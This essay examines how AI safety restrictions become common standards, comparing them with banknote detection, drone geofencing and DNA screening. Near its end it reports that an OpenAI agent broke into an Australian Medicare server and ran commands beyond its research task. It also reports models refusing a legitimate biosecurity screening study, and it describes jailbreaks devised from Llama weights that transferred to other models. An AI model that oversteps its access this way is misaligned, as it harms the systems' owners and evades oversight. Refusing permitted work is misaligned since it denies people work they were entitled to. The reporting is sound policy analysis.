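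Open models' share of use matters much less when the harm is deliberate. If a hosted model refuses to help a swindler, he can download an open one, and it makes little difference to him whether open models have 19% of the market or 1%. The leading providers' controls stop him only if open models are much worse at what he wants to do. Open models can also weaken the controls on hosted ones. Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that also bypassed the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

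Leading providers can therefore keep a dangerous ability out of general use only until less careful developers reach the same level, and that level is becoming more common. In Epoch AI's data, Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

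## How separate restrictions become a common standard

A developer that catches up with the leading providers can adopt existing restrictions instead of inventing its own. It can build on a model that already has some, copy a rival's published rules, download a safety classifier, or train its model to do well on a common test. Each of these makes AI products more alike without any law requiring it, though copying published rules spreads only their wording and not a working control.

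### Inherited and copied rules

A travel agency's chatbot inherits the restrictions of the model it runs on, but the agency may not know who chose them. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a firm in an AI supply chain usually knows its direct suppliers but not everything those suppliers built on. The firm can therefore also inherit a weakness it has no reason to look for.

A model's habits can also spread through the text it produces. Hopkins and colleagues describe a loop in which firms publish articles written with a model, and the developer trains the next version on those articles. Competing developers collect much of the same public text, so their models could acquire each other's habits too.

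Providers also publish usage policies, which list what customers may not do, and anyone can copy them. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 models against ten rules based on research, regulation and major providers' usage policies. A rule from one company's policy could therefore become a test for competitors that had never adopted it.

A company that copies another's rule may still enforce it differently or apply it to a different range of uses. Anthropic and OpenAI stated much the same limits on military use, but the Pentagon accepted only OpenAI's terms.

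### From a list of hazards to a contract

Almost everyone wants models to refuse to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but a common control first requires a definition of the hazard. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that runs industry-wide tests of AI systems, sorts hazards into 12 categories for its AILuminate benchmark, one of which covers indiscriminate weapons. Contreras instead put weapons under illegal activities, with drug manufacturing, hacking and financial crime. A model can score well on this wider category by refusing to help with drugs and fraud, even if it sometimes helps with weapons.

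Testers then write requests in the category and set criteria for judging the answers. A provider whose model does badly can train it to refuse similar requests, remove the relevant science from its training data, or add a classifier. A developer with no safety team can download another company's classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which also means adopting that company's definition of a dangerous request.

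The provider forbids weapons work in its terms. A travel agency that accepts those terms has a reason to hold its own users to them, because the provider could otherwise close its account. Buyers can also put pressure on providers by asking for a minimum test result before they sign. MLCommons (2026) encourages buyers to use its benchmarks when they assess suppliers.

Protection can become narrower as separate restrictions become a common standard. AILuminate's safety test looks at one request and one answer at a time, so it would not detect a model helping someone who spread a weapons project over fifty innocent-looking questions.

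### The common test

Developers used to choose very different safety tests. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. They combined five benchmarks into one set and used it to test 24 models.

AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, is a larger attempt at a common test. MLCommons has used it on 109 models, according to *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. The group behind it includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so these companies help write the test used on their own models. For each language, the safety test has about 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Keeping the second set private stops developers from training on the exact questions. Results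 are available in English and French, and MLCommons has been working on Chinese and Hindi.

Most of the grades compare a model with a reference system. For the reference system, the table uses a hypothetical figure of 120 unacceptable answers to 12,000 prompts, or 1%.

| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference system | 12 to 59 |
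| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 60 to 180 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 181 to 360 |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | More than 360 |

Apart from "Excellent", these grades show whether a model is better or worse than normal, not whether it is safe enough. A model that gave 59 unacceptable answers is "Very Good" here, but would be only "Good" if the reference system had given 100.

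The grades also describe how models behave in ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good", but every model tested became less safe when given jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round its controls. MLCommons has a separate jailbreak benchmark, but it is still a draft and MLCommons doesn't name the models tested.

MLCommons marks the answers automatically, using a combination of openly available safety classifiers that it has trained further. If a provider filters its model's answers with one of the same classifiers, an answer that gets past the filter may get past the marker too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem when one model marked another's answers to exam questions. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted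 wrong answers that it would also have given. Combining several classifiers, as MLCommons does, helps only if they make different mistakes.

### Industry bodies and formal standards

Some controls spread privately. Under a March 2025 agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, tell each other about weaknesses in their models, people trying to exploit them, and dangerous abilities such as help with CBRN weapons (*FMF Information Sharing*). By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

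Such warnings are useful because a jailbreak for one company's model can work on another's, as happened with attacks that researchers devised using Meta's Llama. Secrecy is also sensible, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But it prevents outsiders from checking how much the members have changed, and a small developer outside the Forum may never hear of a weakness that its model shares.

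Formal standards are public, but so far they mostly concern how a company manages its work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions and respond to problems, as CEPA explains. Private auditors certify companies that comply. MLCommons points out that the standard sets no measurable level of safety, so two certified companies could have models that refuse quite different requests.

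A newer proposal deals more directly with the model itself. In April 2026 Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise methods for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers (IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026)). This would make results easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which answers are unacceptable and how many of them to allow.

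In Europe, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, has applied since 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). It covers quality management for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), and doesn't specify what a general chatbot should refuse. The responsible committee was developing another 35 standards, according to Portail Qualité.

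Committees also need a common vocabulary. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) found that engineers, regulators and policymakers use words such as "safety" and "alignment" differently, which makes it harder to agree on rules. Who takes part also matters. In late November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how organisations write AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

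### How alike the models have become

The lists of hazards are already similar. All but one of Contreras's ten rules, the one on misinformation, have a close counterpart among AILuminate's 12 hazards. However, models that follow similar lists can still behave differently.

Contreras tested this in May and June 2025, using a tool from the company Aymara to write 25 prompts for each rule and to mark the answers as safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 prompts that the tool marked inconsistently, which left 226. A human reviewer checked a sample of the marks and agreed with 93% of them.

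Average safety scores ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. Despite this 34-point gap, Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models. The 20 models differed significantly in an overall test (p = .04), but comparisons of individual pairs must correct for the many pairs that could differ by chance. Contreras attributes the lack of significant differences between pairs to the small sample of ten scores per model, one for each rule.

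The method of analysis also hid some of the difference between models. Every model did much better on some rules than on others, and the test treated this variation as noise. But all the models answered the same prompts, so one can compare them rule by rule. Contreras's published statistics imply that comparing them this way removes about three-quarters of the noise and raises the test statistic for differences between models from 1.68 to about 6.4. Gaps of more than about 21 points between two models then become significant, including the gap between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Command R.

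By the same calculation, differences between rules account for about 64% of the variation in scores, and differences between models for only about 15%. The models had much the same strengths and weaknesses, even though some were safer overall. They averaged 95.7% on misinformation, 91.8% on malicious uses such as phishing and 91.1% on hate speech, but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, where the best model scored 45.5%. Contreras notes that the models did best in areas where companies have long moderated content. Scores varied most on sexual content, from 8.7% to 100%.

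Some of the shared weakness may come from the rules. Contreras counted any impersonation of a public figure as a violation, but a developer might consider it satire. The prompts may also have been harder for some rules than for others.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a larger test by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how well they avoided harmful behaviour, but by only 15.9 points in how often they showed helpful behaviour. We would expect this pattern if customers rewarded helpfulness more consistently than safety. But ImpactBench also covers effects that lists of forbidden content usually leave out, such as whether a model supports users' own learning, so the gap in avoiding harm does not show that providers disagree about weapons or hate speech.

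### Whose judgement becomes the standard

A common standard spreads the moral judgements of the people who wrote it. Contreras acknowledges that the ten rules came from a start-up on the US East Coast and may reflect its point of view. Few cultures would object to a ban on nerve-agent recipes, but cultures disagree about sexual content, blasphemy and how to discuss politics. Carroll and colleagues' survey showed that even the weight people give to avoiding harm varies between countries.

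Enforcement is uneven too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Speakers of other languages may therefore get rules that they had no part in writing and that protect them less reliably. MLCommons plans a framework for region- and language-specific tests, which could address both problems if people in each region help write the criteria as well as translate the prompts.

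### When everyone makes the same mistake

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same system, by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can have its own manager rank the candidates or use a program that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

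Suppose two candidates are equally good and a third is unsuitable. Each manager ranks the unsuitable candidate first 30% of the time, second 40% and last 30%. The program never ranks him first, but ranks him second 70% of the time. Each firm is more likely to make a good hire if it uses the program, whatever its rival does. Yet if both use it, they make 130 good hires in 100 rounds, compared with 135 if both rely on their managers. The firm that hires second must accept the program's second choice, who is often the unsuitable candidate, whereas a second manager would judge the remaining candidates independently.

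Later work disputes how much this matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the option to share an algorithm can do only modest harm if firms are free to decline it. In its simulations, firms did best when they all shared an ensemble, which combines the scores of several algorithms.

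The hiring result depends on two firms competing for the same person, so it doesn't apply directly to safety controls. One chatbot's refusal doesn't stop another from refusing the same request. But the two cases share a danger, because models from different suppliers may make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. Across 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions.

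It is hard to say how much agreement between models is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer depends on which models and questions are included, and on how often we would expect independent models to agree. For example, independent models would choose an especially plausible wrong answer more than a third of the time.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the résumés and interviewed the top quarter, about 20% got none. Some of these were presumably weak applicants whom any competent recruiter would reject. But if safety controls are similarly correlated across models, when one model refuses a crime novelist's harmless request, the others may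 refuse it too.

### Whether variety is safer

Variety in models' restrictions helps attackers, because they need only one weak model. For this reason, the research organisation FAR.AI compared how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

Suppose five providers each have a control that a new jailbreak has a 10% chance of defeating. If the controls fail independently, the chance that the jailbreak works on at least one model is 41%. If all five use the same control, the chance is 10%. A common control is therefore safer against a poisoner who needs only one model to answer.

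When the common control fails, though, it fails in all five models and in every product built on them. The average is half a model failing per jailbreak in both cases, but with a common control the models all fail together. That is worse for a bank that keeps a second supplier as a backup, or for a patient who checks one chatbot's medical advice with another.

This comparison assumes that the common control is as strong as the separate ones. Attackers lose their easiest target if the weakest providers adopt the controls of the strongest, but they gain several easy targets if the strongest providers settle for a common test that is easy to pass.

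Providers could keep some variety within a common standard by having two different classifiers check every request. If each misses 10% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 1%. If their mistakes are identical, the second adds nothing. The correlations Kim and colleagues found suggest the benefit would be somewhere in between. The second classifier would also add false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the pair could block almost 2%, including legitimate questions from nurses and novelists.

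## Restrictions built into scanners, drones and gene synthesis

Other suppliers restricted their own products to protect people who never bought them before AI providers did. Photoshop, Adobe's image editor, won't open a detailed picture of a banknote. Drones made by the Chinese company DJI used to stop at the edge of restricted airspace, and many companies that make DNA to order check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. No law required these restrictions when suppliers introduced them, and all three are old enough to show whether voluntary restrictions last.

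### Banknote detection

Central banks were already worried about colour copiers and scanners in the early 1990s. According to Currency News, the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a study group to look for solutions. In May 2000 their governors authorised a system to deter counterfeiting on personal computers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) developed it.

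Central banks embed a digital watermark in the artwork of banknotes, using technology from the company Digimarc. When a copier or image program detects the watermark, it stops and alerts the user.

Central banks paid for the technology. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* explains that the CBCDG commissioned the system and asked Adobe to include it. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that the banks gave the code to the industry for free and that Adobe first used it in Photoshop CS in October 2003. The current agreement for Digimarc's technology runs to the end of 2029.

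The CBCDG says manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily because they recognised the harm counterfeit money does. Adopting it was also easy, because the code was free and few customers ever need to open a picture of a banknote.

Some artists and designers complained that the banknote-detection system would interfere with lawful pictures of money. Adobe acknowledges that some countries permit reproduction for specific purposes, but a program that recognises a watermark can't distinguish an advertisement from a forgery. Adobe reportedly received the detector without details of how it worked. The US Federal Reserve, citing confidentiality agreements, declined to say how many companies used the code, so outsiders cannot measure how widespread the system is.

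Users also worried about privacy. The CBCDG says that the system doesn't track anyone and that independent testers have confirmed this. An AI provider that reads conversations to spot misuse could not give the same assurance.

The victims of counterfeiting are third parties, like a pensioner cheated by a swindler using a chatbot. Nobody reimburses a shopkeeper who accepts a fake note, according to the CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But counterfeits also undermine confidence in cash, which gave central banks a reason to pay for prevention. No comparable institution exists to commission a fraud detector that would protect the pensioner and give it to every AI provider.

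### Drone geofencing

Geofencing compares a drone's satellite position with a map of places where it should not fly. Fortune (2015) reported in November that DJI would send a "mandatory" update to its drones in the United States and Europe starting in December. The update would warn pilots near a restricted area and stop the drone from entering it. DJI was also working with the start-up AirMap to add temporary restrictions around events like the US Open tennis tournament, where a drone had recently crashed into the stands during a match. DJI's rival 3D Robotics also had a geofencing feature.

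DJI's geofencing blocked flights over airports, power plants and government buildings such as the White House, and could also respond to emergencies such as wildfires, according to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*. Newsshooter gave it as an example of a voluntary safety feature, meant to stop pilots from entering restricted airspace by accident. It protected airline passengers and kept pilots from breaking the law unintentionally. Pilots with permission to fly near an airport benefited less, since the drone would stop there too unless DJI lifted the block.

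DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) calls DJI the world's largest civilian drone manufacturer. A company that large can impose a restriction without losing many customers to rivals. It can also remove one from many drones at once, as DJI did in the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI replaced its no-fly zones there with "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (DJI, 2025). Pilots now see an alert they can bypass. They still need the FAA's permission to fly in controlled airspace, but the drone no longer stops them if they don't have it.

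DJI had made the same change in the UK and several EU countries from January 2024, starting with countries that had official maps in a suitable format. It defended the US change by arguing that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight. DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, added that Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and position, now helped authorities enforce the rules (quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*).

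Remote ID can help the police find a pilot, but a block prevents the flight. The threat of a fine may be enough to deter a hobbyist who wants to keep flying. It will do less to deter someone who has disabled the broadcast or expects to leave before the police arrive. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) noted that an unauthorised DJI drone had just collided with a firefighting plane, though a single accident so close to the change doesn't show what effect the change had.

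DJI removed the blocks while US politicians were threatening to ban its drones on security grounds, even though keeping them might have made the company look more responsible. Its explanation suggests that official maps and Remote ID had given it less reason to enforce the government's flight restrictions itself. The voluntary control had lasted about nine years, and new government rules seem to have led DJI to drop it sooner.

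### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialist suppliers to develop vaccines, medicines and crops. A few orders could be dangerous because many viruses have short genomes. The virus that causes Covid-19 has only about 30,000 bases, the units of genetic code. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* warns that a skilled person could assemble a working virus from ordered fragments.

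Mehta and Hopkins (2026) recount in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that in 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately. In 2009, though no law required it, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to check both the sequences in each order and the customers. Concern about reputation and the prospect of regulation both played a part. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* attributes the industry's early work partly to a wish to ensure that any government requirements would be well reasoned.

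The consortium's share of the market is uncertain. Its five founders claimed about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium now has 36 companies, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* still gives its share as about 80%. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) traces the figure to 2009 and finds that nobody has verified it. RAND also cites an estimate that five large suppliers, all members, earn 45–50% of the industry's revenue.

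The consortium looks much smaller when measured by number of companies instead of sales. RAND describes a worldwide list of 1,000 suppliers, including 69 known to screen and 16 known not to. The practices of the other 915 are largely unknown. Some probably screen, since anyone can follow the consortium's guidelines without joining. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of having more than 80% of companies screen by 2030. This is far more ambitious than covering 80% of the market, because hundreds of small suppliers would have to screen.

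Those small suppliers matter because an attacker can try one after another. If four in five suppliers screened perfectly and the rest didn't screen at all, someone who tried five at random would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one that didn't screen (1 − 0.8⁵). Reporting refused orders would make this riskier for the attacker, but suppliers told RAND that they had no established way to report suspicious orders outside the consortium and knew of no contacts in the EU. Even consortium members keep their own databases of dangerous sequences and handle matches differently.

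### What screening costs

Comparing a sequence with a database is cheap, but finding out whether a customer has a good reason to order it takes somebody's time. For orders of more than 200 base pairs, *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites average costs of £0.10 for checking the sequence and £0.95 for checking the customer. When the sequence check flags an order, these costs rise to £0.53 and £73.

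Acelas and colleagues then tested whether AI could do some of this work. They gave two human experts and several language models 41 customer profiles, each with a simulated order for a dangerous sequence. The screeners had to verify the customer's employer and email address, search sanctions lists and look for relevant research. The best model was right 90.2% of the time and the experts 89.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI-assisted check, in which a human still decided whether to ship the order, cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for the human check. Neither figure includes later correspondence with the customer.

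Acelas and colleagues were working on preventing biological attacks, but they had to exclude several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because the models' controls against such attacks often made them refuse the task.

Companies that screen pay these costs, while everyone benefits. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* warns that these companies may struggle to compete with those that don't screen, especially for customers who want fast delivery and few questions. Falling DNA prices make this worse because the fixed cost of screening takes a larger share of each sale, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, points out. AI providers could face the same problem if the price of processing text falls faster than the cost of checking it.

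Some researchers reward screening by committing to order only from companies that do it, which protects strangers much more than it protects the researchers. But buyers have no agreed way to verify that a supplier screens well, so a company can take credit for screening without doing it thoroughly.

### What governments now require

Suppliers that screen therefore have a commercial reason to want a law requiring their competitors to screen too, and major US companies have endorsed one. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that mandatory screening would not let big firms capture the regulator, because the market is fragmented and cheap screening tools exist. Mehta and Hopkins see a greater risk of capture, because large companies can comply more easily.

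The US government published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened orders, but relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they did so. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced this framework with a stricter policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to use certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a verified tool, check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

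The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to start. Bills before both houses of Congress would extend screening to private orders.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language article relaying a report in Science, describes other gaps in the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that an attacker could split an order into pieces shorter than 50 bases and buy them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a laboratory, apply only to new machines.

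The health department will also publish a list of suppliers that comply, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest buyers need such a list, but attackers can also use it to learn which suppliers to avoid. Monrad and colleagues want attackers to remain unsure which companies would let an order through. Attackers would still have some doubt, since a supplier missing from the list may screen orders anyway.

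Elsewhere, screening remains mostly voluntary. The UK issued guidance in October 2024, and a New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled over other provisions. China has no national guidance, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the consortium. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the proposal in 2027.

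RAND estimates that mandatory screening in the EU would bring average net benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €1.1 billion if only recipients of EU research money had to use suppliers that screen, and €193 million under a voluntary code. These figures depend on guesses about rare disasters, and Sentinel Bio, the organisation behind Monrad and colleagues' targets, helped to fund the study. The ranking is more believable than the amounts, because closing the last gaps would leave attackers without an easy source.

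### How the cases compare with AI models

| | Banknote detection | Drone geofencing | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Several leading manufacturers; the full number is secret | One very large maker and smaller rivals | Five firms with about half of revenue; perhaps 1,000 in all |
| Who bore the cost | Central banks paid for the technology; manufacturers added it to their products | DJI, and pilots with a good reason to enter a blocked area | Suppliers that screen, and customers whose orders they delay |
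| Whether buyers wanted it | Little sign that they did; some designers objected | Useful against accidental violations, otherwise a limit | Some researchers insist on it; others prefer speed |
| Whether it lasted without law | Yes, for more than 20 years | For about nine years in the United States | Yes among members, but it never reached the whole market |

Banknote detection is the most encouraging example of a market adopting controls without rules, but it had unusual advantages. The companies that adopted it did not have to pay for it, and it hardly affected ordinary customers. Central banks also control how banknotes look, so they can add marks for software to recognise. A request for help with a fraud has no such mark, so an AI provider will make more mistakes in identifying one.

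Such a detector is also harder to build into open software. Central banks kept its workings secret, which is possible in Photoshop because Adobe doesn't publish the program's code. A program with public code would have to reveal the detector or leave it out, and anyone could delete it if it were included. People can avoid the detector by using an old or different image editor, so it probably works best against casual counterfeiters who use whatever program they have.

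Like the provider of a hosted model, DJI can add or remove a control for all its customers with an update, and they have little say in the decision. But an airport's boundary is much easier to define than a dangerous conversation. Also, a pilot who defeats a geofence alters only one drone, whereas any number of people can download an altered open-weight model.

DNA suppliers resemble providers of hosted AI models even more closely, because they see each order before filling it, can check who placed it, and can refuse it. Both are also vulnerable to customers who divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces.

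A benchtop synthesiser is the closest equivalent to an open-weight model, since the customer operates it where the supplier can't see how it is used. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use. A manufacturer can build this check into equipment that is hard to alter, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't supply the hardware it runs on.

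The new check won't cover synthesisers already in use, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer a trade-in. But those machines need a supply of chemicals and will eventually wear out. A downloaded open-weight model needs only a computer, and a buy-back scheme would be pointless because the seller could keep a copy.

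## Harm to outsiders and rivalry between providers

Central banks pay for software that protects shopkeepers from forged banknotes. Nobody has the same reason to pay to protect a woman whose photograph a stranger feeds into an image generator, or a pensioner who receives messages a swindler wrote with a chatbot. Better information about models would not change this, because buyers who knew exactly how much harm a model did would still pay to prevent only the harm that affected them.

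### The part of the harm that buyers bear

Suppose a provider and its customers together spend x on making a model safer, and the expected harm is then H/x, so that doubling the spending halves the harm. They bear a share s of the harm through refunds, fines and lost business, and outsiders bear the rest. The provider and its customers do best if they minimise their own total cost:

x + sH/x

This total is lowest when x is the square root of sH. All of the harm counts for society, so the best x for society is the square root of H. If H is 100 and the paying parties bear 4% of the harm, they spend 2, but the best amount for society is 10.

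| Share of the harm that the paying parties bear | Their spending on safety | Remaining harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 4% | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| 25% | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If the paying parties bear 4% of the harm, raising spending from 2 to 3 would reduce total harm by nearly 17 but save them only about 0.67, less than the 1 it would cost them.

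Growth in the provider's business doesn't close this gap. If it grew until H was 10,000, the paying parties would spend 20 instead of 2, but the best amount would rise to 100. They would still spend a fifth of the best amount, because the ratio depends only on s.

The example is also favorable to the market because it assumes that the same spending protects both customers and outsiders. Sometimes it does, as when a driver pays for good brakes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mentions a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' buyers. But if outsiders need a separate control, such as a fraud detector, the paying parties may bear almost none of the harm it would prevent, and so may spend almost nothing on it.

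### Losses larger than the firm

A company cannot lose more than it owns. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 500, the expected loss to society is 5. If the company responsible has assets of 50, its own expected loss is only 0.5, even if the law makes it liable for the full loss.

A precaution that costs 2 and halves the chance of the disaster would save society 2.5 and the company 0.25, so the company would not buy it. It would have even less reason to make the disaster smaller. Reducing the loss from 500 to 100 would be worth 4 to society and nothing to the company, which would go bankrupt either way.

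Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. A provider with billions in revenue is judgment-proof only against very large disasters, but a much smaller disaster could exceed what a start-up or a travel agency can pay. A small competitor therefore expects to pay less for the same danger than a large one. Compulsory insurance could make up for this if insurers were able to judge the risk.

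### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could get it to edit photographs of real people to undress them by typing a few words, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Some of these people were children.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. These posts appeared over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made just over three million sexualised images of men, women or children in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly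 4.6 million images Grok had made, with the help of AI classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, and applied that share to the total.

These figures are not counts of victims. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that CCDH's definition included people in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH also did not look at users' prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok generated from text alone. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis of more than 20,000 images, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. The methods differ, but all three analyses found sexualised or scantily dressed people in a large share of Grok's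 images.

xAI's customers used Grok to undress people in photographs who had bought nothing from the company. Musk joined in at first, reposting pictures of himself and others in bikinis. Vergnolle writes that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

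After the scandal broke, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users on 9 January, which Engadget described as turning the problem into "a premium feature". Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. The speed of this restriction suggests that cost had not been the obstacle, but the restriction was incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said that those people had not consented.

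Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, and Britain, India and the United States were among those that opened investigations. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But Ofcom opened its case in January and was only moving towards a decision in October. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. A company deciding how much to spend on safety will give such a fine less weight because it would come late and might never come at all.

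The EU's Digital Services Act should already have helped, because it requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that adding new rules is better than enforcing the old ones.

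### A breach with no customer involved

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government health body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

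OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

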